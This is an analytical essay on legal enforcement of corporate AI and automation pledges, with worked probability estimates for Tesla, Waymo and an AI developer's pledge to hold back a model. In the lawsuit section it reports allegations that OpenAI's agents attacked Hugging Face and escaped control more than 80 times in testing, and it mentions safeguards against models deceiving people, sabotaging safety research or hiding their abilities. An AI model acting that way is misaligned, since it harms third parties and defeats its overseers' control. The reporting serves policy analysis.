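A legal duty can give a company more reason to keep a pledge. A fine increases what the company loses if outsiders catch it breaking the pledge, and a regulator's power to demand documents makes it more likely that they will. Dockworkers made their limits on automation legally binding by writing them into a contract, but a pledge that a company makes on its own can also become binding. A few recent laws require AI developers to follow their own published policies, and older laws against misleading customers and investors apply to companies in every industry.

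### Laws that bind developers to their own policies

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer largely decides what to promise in its framework, but it violates the law if it then fails to follow the framework. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The final version of New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

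The table compares these two laws with the other main routes by which a pledge can gain legal force.

| Law | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
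| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most advanced models; following the EU code of practice is one way to show this | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Do not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually none for a first violation; about $53,000 for each violation of a later order | 1938, for deception |
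| California unfair competition law | Do not use unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices | State attorney general and local prosecutors; injured customers can seek refunds | $2,500 per violation | 1977, in its present place in the code |
| Federal securities law, rule 10b-5 | Do not mislead investors about anything material | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | No fixed cap on investors' damages | 1942 |

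The two state laws cover only a small share of corporate pledges about automation. Their main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law affects Amazon's promise to halve injuries or OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment. But xAI's honesty threshold was part of its safety framework. xAI released a model that broke the threshold four months before SB 53 took effect, and the same release in 2026 could have led to a fine if the company met the revenue test.

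The European arrangement is less direct. The AI Act is binding, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise to create a safety framework, implement it, explain every change to it, and review at least once a year whether they followed it, recording any lapses and the reasons. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

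The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter. Meta is not listed. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies outside the code must prove their compliance in other ways and may receive more requests for information. Breaking the code does not automatically break the law. Still, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code when it enforces the AI Act, and *Article 101* (European Commission) requires it to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission's powers are broader than California's under SB 53. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

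### How much the penalties change

Legislators in both states weakened their bills before finishing them. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether each developer had followed its own policy, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A California Legislature analysis lists further changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut one penalty from $10 million to $1 million and another from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

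In the earlier example, a developer had promised to finish its safety tests before releasing a model. Keeping the promise cost a net $250 million, secretly breaking it had an expected cost of $150 million, and openly revising it cost $100 million. With a 30% chance of detection, a $1 million fine adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of secretly breaking the promise. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, which adds $180 million and makes secretly breaking the promise the most expensive choice, at $330 million.

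Openly revising the promise is still the easiest option in both cases. SB 53 allows it if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The European code is stricter because it requires an updated framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art", though companies and regulators can disagree about what that means.

SB 53 may do more by making violations more likely to be detected. It forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill.

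Federal law could still displace both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls them "prime targets" for a challenge under an executive order in which President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune, those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread "ambiguous" wording, which the company had tried to clarify in the model's safety report.

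Ambiguity is a limited defence under SB 53. The law excuses reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading statements, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework. On that charge, OpenAI would need a court to accept its reading of the framework. Courts often resolve an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, though none has decided whether to read safety frameworks that way. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework before the release. "Broken" is the more likely code, because OpenAI wrote the rule and conceded that its safeguards might not appear to meet it.

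The second complaint, from September, involves a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

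OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulation. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, since OpenAI tested for both and published results. It is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. If OpenAI never assigned a tier for it, OpenAI did not follow its new framework. If OpenAI assigned one privately, it probably still broke SB 53, which requires a summary of such assessments and their results by the day of release. The commitment to assign tiers is best coded "broken" for loss of control, unless OpenAI can show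 that it assessed the risk and reported the result in another form.

The maximum fine would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. Neither complaint had led to a ruling under SB 53 by early December.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted against OpenAI that autumn, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. He had opened a formal investigation in August, and he served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported that the state sued on 16 November.

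The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the state's argument depends on OpenAI's promises. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

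California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened inside an AI company, so a legal duty may not improve detection much.

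The older law carries a maximum penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but it may pose a greater risk to OpenAI than SB 53 does because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company may commit deception if it makes a promise it never intended to keep or falsely describes its present conduct, but it does not do so merely by changing its mind. "We test our models in sealed environments" is therefore easier to challenge in court than "we will build a safe model".

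The FTC has turned voluntary promises into legal obligations this way before. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order against further deception. The order came with no fine, but it made one possible if Facebook violated it. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for doing so.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and has confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation is not a finding that either company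 deceived anyone. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that the company used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

Tesla's case shows how slow this route can be. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that this marketing was deceptive. It could have suspended Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but first gave the company time to correct the problem. Tesla stopped marketing its cars there under the Autopilot name, and in February 2026 the department confirmed that it would not suspend the licence. By then the case had lasted more than three years, and buyers still did not have a self-driving car.

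Buyers may get more from the courts. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed groups of California buyers to sue Tesla together over its claim that their cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. She did not decide whether Tesla had misled them. That same month, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver was using Autopilot. The jury based its verdict on a defective design and inadequate warnings, not on Tesla's missed dates.

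### What investors can sue over

Investors have more trouble suing over a missed date. A 1995 law protects a company's forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew they were false. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly on these grounds. A chief executive who sincerely believes an unrealistic date is therefore fairly safe from such suits, even after postponing it many times.

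False claims about what a system already does are riskier. Presto Automation sold software that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the software removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that most orders still needed human help. Presto settled without paying a penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

The protection for forward-looking statements also does not cover initial public offerings. A company that exaggerates its safety commitments in its first prospectus, the document it gives to potential shareholders, takes a larger legal risk than one that does so in a blog post.

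Shareholder lawsuits do little to enforce the limits a company pledges, because breaking a limit often makes the company more profitable. Shareholders would have lost nothing when Google began selling AI for military use. They have a claim only if the company misled them and the share price fell when the truth came out, for example after a serious accident.

### Do such laws lead companies to promise less?

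If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, its lawyers have a reason to keep those rules short and vague. In the main example, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy for legal compliance. Gallagher objects that the new document is much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. An auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it requires so little.

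There is a good case for keeping two documents. Anthropic has described its scaling policy as its own view of best practice, which may go beyond what regulators require. It revised that policy eight times in under three years and included goals it thought it might miss. If missing any of them could lead to a fine, it would make sense to delete the ambitious ones. The voluntary policy is still partly subject to law, because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk in either document.

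Gallagher also cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. But without detailed rules, a company is free to promise almost nothing.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing does not show that the law caused the change. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into a separate document, and the reason it gave, that rivals were not making similar promises, would have applied without the law.

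OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have promised more on loss of control because of regulation. Its legal framework covers that risk, which its older voluntary one does not. The legal framework's four categories are the same four that the European code requires signatories to examine. Companies are likely to promise what a law specifically requires and to be vague elsewhere. New York may get somewhat more detailed frameworks than California, because it requires developers to describe their methods "in detail" and lets a new state office write further rules.

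Companies may also want stricter laws for commercial reasons. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That possible motive is a reason to examine the details of OpenAI's proposal, but it does not make stricter rules a bad idea.

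### When oversight makes companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when legal oversight leads companies to keep their own commitments. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Joining implied a commitment to self-policing, but a facility could report one violation and change nothing else, so Short and Toffel examined whether compliance later improved, and under what conditions.

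Facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment and if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can support conventional enforcement but cannot replace it.

The study was observational, so facilities that joined without a threat may have been better managed to begin with. Air pollution inspectors also had established limits and instruments, whereas regulators still lack agreed ways to measure many of the risks from AI. With those caveats, the result suggests that regular inspection matters more than whether a penalty exists. SB 53 created no inspectors, and its audit requirement was dropped. The EU's AI Office can examine models, and New York's new office will oversee compliance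 from January, but neither has much of a record yet.

The finding about poor compliers also applies to individual companies. A developer that has ignored small promises, such as publishing a risk tier, is less likely than its rivals to keep a costly one, even if the law requires it to.

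## Putting a number on a pledge: worked examples

Past compliance, cost, competition and law all affect whether a company keeps a pledge, and anyone who has to act on the pledge needs to combine these factors into one estimate. The discount is the difference between that estimate and 100%. If a company has an estimated 40% chance of keeping its pledge, the discount is 60 percentage points.

### The calculation

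1. Take the starting rate for that kind of pledge. For a limit, it is about 35%.
2. Turn it into odds by dividing the chance that the company keeps the pledge by the chance that it doesn't (0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54).
3. Multiply the odds by a factor for each predictor that adds new information. A factor above 1 makes keeping more likely, and a factor below 1 makes it less likely.
4. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.
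5. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest factors that seem defensible, and report the range.

Working in odds avoids impossible answers. Adding 30 points to an 80% chance gives 110%, but no factor can push the odds past certainty.

A factor measures how much more common a feature is among kept pledges than among failed ones. Of the ten pledges compared earlier, companies kept four and failed to keep five, and one cannot be judged. Two of the four kept pledges were cheap to keep, but none of the five failed ones was. That zero would make the factor infinite, so we add two imaginary pledges to each group, one cheap and one not. The share of cheap pledges is then 3 in 6 among those kept and 1 in 7 among those that failed, which gives a factor of 3.5. The same method gives a factor of about 0.6 for high cost.

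Ten hand-picked cases can't support a factor of 3.5 for low cost, so a factor of 2 is a safer judgement. Doubling the odds raises the chance that a company keeps a limit that costs little to keep from 35% to 52%. A factor of 1.5 would give 45%, and 3.5 would give 65%.

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. In that comparison, the two pledges that cost little to keep were also the two with little rivalry. Someone who doubled the odds for low cost and again for low rivalry would get 68%, but both doublings would rest on the same two cases.

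### Three numbers to keep apart

- Survival is the chance that the company leaves the terms unchanged until they apply.
- Compliance is the chance that the company does what it promised if the terms survive.
- The added effect is, as before, the difference that the pledge itself makes, here measured in percentage points.

Multiplying survival by compliance gives the chance that the company keeps its original promise. Of the 1,041 firms with emissions targets for 2020, 721 (about 69%) were still reporting on their target at the end, and 88% of those said they had met it. The product is the 61% starting rate (0.69 × 0.88).

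The 35% rate for limits already accounts for companies that withdrew or weakened their pledges, so multiplying it by a separate chance that the pledge survives would count those cases twice.

### Tesla: owners' cars by June 2027

Tesla says unsupervised driving will reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, through its managed taxi fleet. Lambert reports that Tesla gave this date in response to a question backed by shareholders holding about 1.1 million shares.

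A checkable version of Tesla's pledge might read: "By 30 June 2027, at least 100 privately owned Teslas have carried passengers with nobody supervising from inside or nearby." It should exclude the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Otherwise Tesla could meet the target by selling Cybercabs, even if people who had bought ordinary Teslas still couldn't use them unsupervised.

No other industry has a good starting rate for unproven technology, so this estimate uses Tesla's own record. A simple rule for short records, introduced by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 18th century, estimates the chance of success as (kept + 1) ÷ (total + 2). Adding one kept promise and one missed promise prevents a short run of failures from producing an estimate of zero. Tesla met one of the nine main targets whose outcomes are known, so its estimated chance of success is (1 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or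 about 18%.

The rule's main weakness is treating each target as a separate trial with the same chance of success. Tesla's five targets from 2016 to 2020 were mostly repeated forecasts of one product. Counting them as a single failure leaves one success in five trials, for which the rule gives 29%. A wider count of about 30 self-driving forecasts since 2013, two of which came true on time, gives 9%.

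The rule also does not account for progress. An engineering project often has its worst record just before it succeeds, because it has missed every earlier date. Laplace noticed a similar problem when he used the rule to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that someone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident than the count alone could justify.

Tesla's engineering is the best reason to go above 18%. Its robotaxis now drive without a supervisor in eight cities, which they could not do when most of the earlier target dates passed, and the new target covers only areas where that service runs. A factor of 3 seems reasonable for both facts together, but it is a judgement, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

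| Starting rate from Tesla's record | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (about 30 forecasts) | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| 18% (nine main targets) | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 29% (early targets counted once) | 38% | 55% | 71% |

The central estimate is 40%, with a reasonable range of 25% to 55%. Elon Musk's habit of naming early dates is no reason to lower the estimate further, because the low starting rate already accounts for it. But the date for this particular product has already slipped, which is a warning sign. In July 2025 Musk said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026.

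The added effect is probably small, since Tesla would want to sell this product whether or not it had named a quarter.

### Waymo: a million rides a week

Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying people should expect the company to be "offering one million trips per week" by the end of 2026. The test is whether passengers take a million paid rides in some week ending by 31 December. That is a stricter and more natural reading of "offering" than having enough cars for a million trips.

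With less than a month left, recent growth is a much better guide than any starting rate.

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | More than 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| January 2026 | More than 450,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

The May 2024 figure comes from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the August figure from Fortune (2024). The April 2025 and March 2026 figures come from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The January figure comes from a Waymo filing with California's regulator, and the November figure from Sacra, a research firm.

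"More than" gives only a minimum, and the actual number could be much higher. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo put its number of rides at more than 400,000 when it announced a funding round in February, a month after telling the regulator that it provided more than 450,000. Both statements can be true, but neither gives the actual number of rides.

California's data allows a better estimate of Waymo's current national total. Weekly rides in the state reached 330,400 in April, about two thirds of the national figure Waymo announced in March, and about 357,000 by September. If California still accounted for two thirds of rides in September, the national total was about 540,000. Its share has probably fallen as Waymo opened in other states, and at 60% the total would be about 600,000.

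The next table starts from 600,000 in the middle of September and projects three and a half months ahead.

| Growth that continues | Monthly rate | Weekly rides at the end of December |
|---|---|---|
| California, April to September 2026 | 1.6% | 630,000 |
| All cities, April 2025 to March 2026 | 6.5% | 750,000 |
| All cities, May 2024 to March 2026 | 11% | 870,000 |
| California, July and August average to September 2026 | 24% | 1.3 million |

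Waymo needed to grow about 16% a month. Only the last row shows growth that fast, and it mostly reflects the recovery that Hubbard links to the return of freeway driving. A company can win back lost customers quickly once, but not every month.

A reasonable estimate is 3%, with a range of 1% to 8%. The upper end allows for both a large, unannounced increase in Waymo's fleet and an unusually busy holiday week. Hong reports that revenue at the Alphabet division that includes Waymo rose by only 8% in a year, which doesn't suggest rapid unreported growth, though the division also contains other businesses.

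Waymo had also hoped to enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026, but at the end of October it was operating in 15 in total. This needs no separate adjustment because slow expansion is one reason ridership is low.

The target was reasonable earlier in the year. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that the service was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in February. To reach a million from there, Waymo had to grow about 9% a month, slower than its average since May 2024. The same method would then have predicted that Waymo would probably meet the target, so a forecast based on growth needs updating whenever new figures appear. If growth returns to 6.5% a month, Waymo will reach a million around May 2027, and the pledge will count as kept late.

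### An AI developer's promise to hold back a model

Suppose a developer promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will not release any model that can do the work of its whole research staff until outside experts accept its safeguards. The developer expects to build such a model in about three years.

If r is the chance each year that the developer weakens or withdraws the promise, the chance that the promise survives three years is (1 − r)³. If r is 30%, that chance is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

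Few cases can be used to estimate r. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, which implies a yearly chance of ending of about 34%. Google's ban on weapons work lasted six years and eight months, or about 14% a year. Both figures are probably too high for limits in general because they come only from promises that ended. But Anthropic's promise is a much closer match than Google's, and the AI Safety Index found that four leading developers had weakened their commitments to pause. The central value of 30% is a judgement based on these facts.

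The probability of compliance needs a separate estimate. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards before releasing the model that might have needed them, while xAI released a model that broke its honesty threshold within a week. Holding back a much more powerful model would be a far greater sacrifice than either of those rules required. The developer might also decide that its model fell just short of the threshold. A central estimate of 60% is generous but defensible.

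| Yearly chance of revision | Three-year survival | Kept, if compliance is 40% | Kept, if compliance is 60% | Kept, if compliance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 25% | 37% | 49% |
| 30% | 34% | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| 40% | 22% | 9% | 13% | 17% |

The central estimate is 21%, and it applies only if the developer builds such a model in three years. If progress is slower, the promise may go untested for longer, giving the developer more time to revise it.

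A constant yearly rate is convenient but unrealistic, because companies tend to revise limits when a product comes close to them. Suppose the chance of revision is 10% in each of the first two years and 60% in the third, when a product nears the limit. The promise then has a 32% chance of surviving all three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4), almost the same as before. But after two years without a revision, the constant rate would give it a 70% chance of surviving the third, when the real chance is 40%. Surviving years in which it didn't restrict the company is therefore weak evidence that a promise will last.

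The pledge adds less than 21 points, because the developer might have held the model back anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 without any earlier pledge that clearly required it. Suppose the chance of similar restraint without a pledge is 15%. If the developer would show that restraint only in cases where it would also keep a pledge, because both depend on what kind of company it is, the pledge adds 6 points (21 − 15). If the two are independent, the developer holds back with a probability of 33% (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.15), and the pledge adds about 18 points. The real effect is probably between those figures.

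### "Robots will not replace our workers"

Forecasters can't put a meaningful probability on this promise until they decide what to compare the workforce with. Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers installs robots. Three years later, it handles 30% more goods with 900 people and has dismissed nobody. Without the robots, it would have needed 1,300 people.

| Baseline | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
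| Dismissals | None | Kept |
| Today's workforce | 900 against 1,000 | Broken |
| The workforce without robots | 900 against 1,300 | Broken |

A manager, a town council and an economist could agree on the facts and still give this promise very different probabilities, because each interprets it differently. Averaging their answers would not give the probability for any of the three interpretations.

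Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers. If 30% of the workforce leaves each year and the owner replaces none of them, 343 workers remain after three years (1,000 × 0.7³). In good times, a 90% chance that the owner keeps a promise of no dismissals would be reasonable, but the promise itself has close to zero effect because the owner has little need to dismiss people anyway.

A warehouse keeps a promise to maintain today's workforce only if the volume of goods it handles grows at least as fast as output per worker. In the example, volume grew by 30% and output per worker by 44%, so the workforce shrank. Anyone with forecasts of both can estimate the chance that the warehouse will keep its promise. A recession could reduce volume enough to cause job cuts even if the robots worked badly.

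Nobody can observe the workforce that would have existed without robots, so this version of the promise cannot be judged unless the company names a comparison group in advance, such as similar warehouses that it has not automated.

### Scoring the forecasts later

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

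Suppose both Tesla and Waymo miss their dates. The forecasts above would score:

((0.40 − 0)² + (0.03 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.16 + 0.0009) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.08

If both companies miss their deadlines, someone who took them at their word scores 1, and someone who gave them no chance scores a perfect 0. Two forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish good judgement from pessimism. If Tesla delivers on time and Waymo doesn't, the forecasts above score 0.18 and the pessimist scores 0.5.

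The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes Tesla has a 40% chance of success, reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 0% gives a worse expected score of 0.40.

A forecaster needs dozens of results before the score means much. The most useful comparison is with the score from applying the starting rate to every pledge. If the adjusted forecasts don't score better, the factors are adding noise and the forecaster should use smaller ones or drop them.

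Long-term limits are hard to score because the outcome may not be known for years. One solution is to forecast each year whether the wording will still be in place 12 months later, then check the forecast against an archive of policies. The forecaster should also decide beforehand how to treat pledges that are eventually marked "cannot be judged". Leaving them out is reasonable as long as the forecaster reports how many there were.

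### What to do with the number

A regulator should look first at the pledge's added effect. In the AI example, a 33% chance of restraint leaves a 67% chance that the developer releases the model without accepted safeguards. If the pledge persuaded the regulator to shelve a rule that would have worked better, the public would be worse off than with no pledge. A regulator who wants to give the company a chance could write the rule now and have it take effect automatically if the company weakens the pledge's terms. The company's revision clause would then be much less dangerous, because a rule would already be written when the company used it.

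For an investor, a missed date usually means a delay, and the length of that delay can matter more than the exact probability of meeting the date. Suppose a business is worth $100 a share if a product arrives on time and $85 if it arrives a year late. With a 40% chance of success, the shares are worth $91 (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 85), only 9% less than if success were certain. Changing the chance to 25% or 55% moves that value by about $2. But if a longer delay would cut the late value to $60, the shares are worth $76 at the same 40% chance. Tesla's investors should therefore spend less time arguing about whether the chance is 40% or 50% and more time working out what happens if the company misses again.

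A workers' representative should settle the baseline before discussing probabilities. A 90% chance of no dismissals is good news for current members but is little guide to how many members the union will have in five years. The representative can ask for the company's forecasts of volume and output per worker, and compare them with what it has told investors about savings. If these suggest a smaller workforce, guaranteed hours or paid retraining may be worth more than a general assurance about robots. A worker deciding when to retrain should also not treat a 40% chance that the technology will arrive by June 2027 as a reason to assume it won't arrive in 2028.

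### Wording that earns a smaller discount

All three can ask the company for better terms. The table gives some common phrases and stronger replacements.

| Common wording | Wording to ask for | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsupervised driving next year" | "By 30 June 2027, at least 100 privately owned cars will have carried passengers in these cities with nobody supervising" | Outsiders can tell whether the company delivered |
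| "We may update this policy" | "We will publish any weaker version 180 days before it takes effect, and it will not apply to models already in training" | Survival |
| "Unless competitors act differently" | "Unless a named outside body confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model" | Survival |
| "We will test models where appropriate" | "An outside evaluator will test every new model, and we will publish the results before the public can use it" | Compliance |
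| "Robots will not replace our workers" | "Paid hours at this site, including agency staff, will not fall below the 2026 total before 2030" | The baseline |

The notice period may be the most valuable of these for a limit. If it halved the yearly chance of revision in the AI example, from 30% to 15%, the chance that the developer keeps its promise would rise from 21% to 37%. Whether 180 days' notice would have that much effect is unknown, but even if it had none, legislators would have half a year to respond to a planned revision.

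A financial penalty can do more than careful wording to make a company keep its promise. In the earlier example of the unfinished safety tests, keeping the promise cost the developer a net $250 million, revising it cost $100 million, and secretly breaking it cost an expected $150 million. Suppose the developer had deposited $350 million that it would lose if it revised the promise or was caught breaking it by outsiders. Revising the promise would then cost $450 million and secretly breaking it an expected $255 million (0.3 × $850 million), so keeping it would be the cheapest choice by $5 million.

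Few companies would volunteer for that, but a large customer or a union could negotiate a smaller version in a contract. If the company refuses, that is a reason to lower the estimate, because a company that privately expects to succeed has less to lose from a firm date or a penalty. The reduction should be modest, since a cautious lawyer may object to firm wording even when the engineers are confident.
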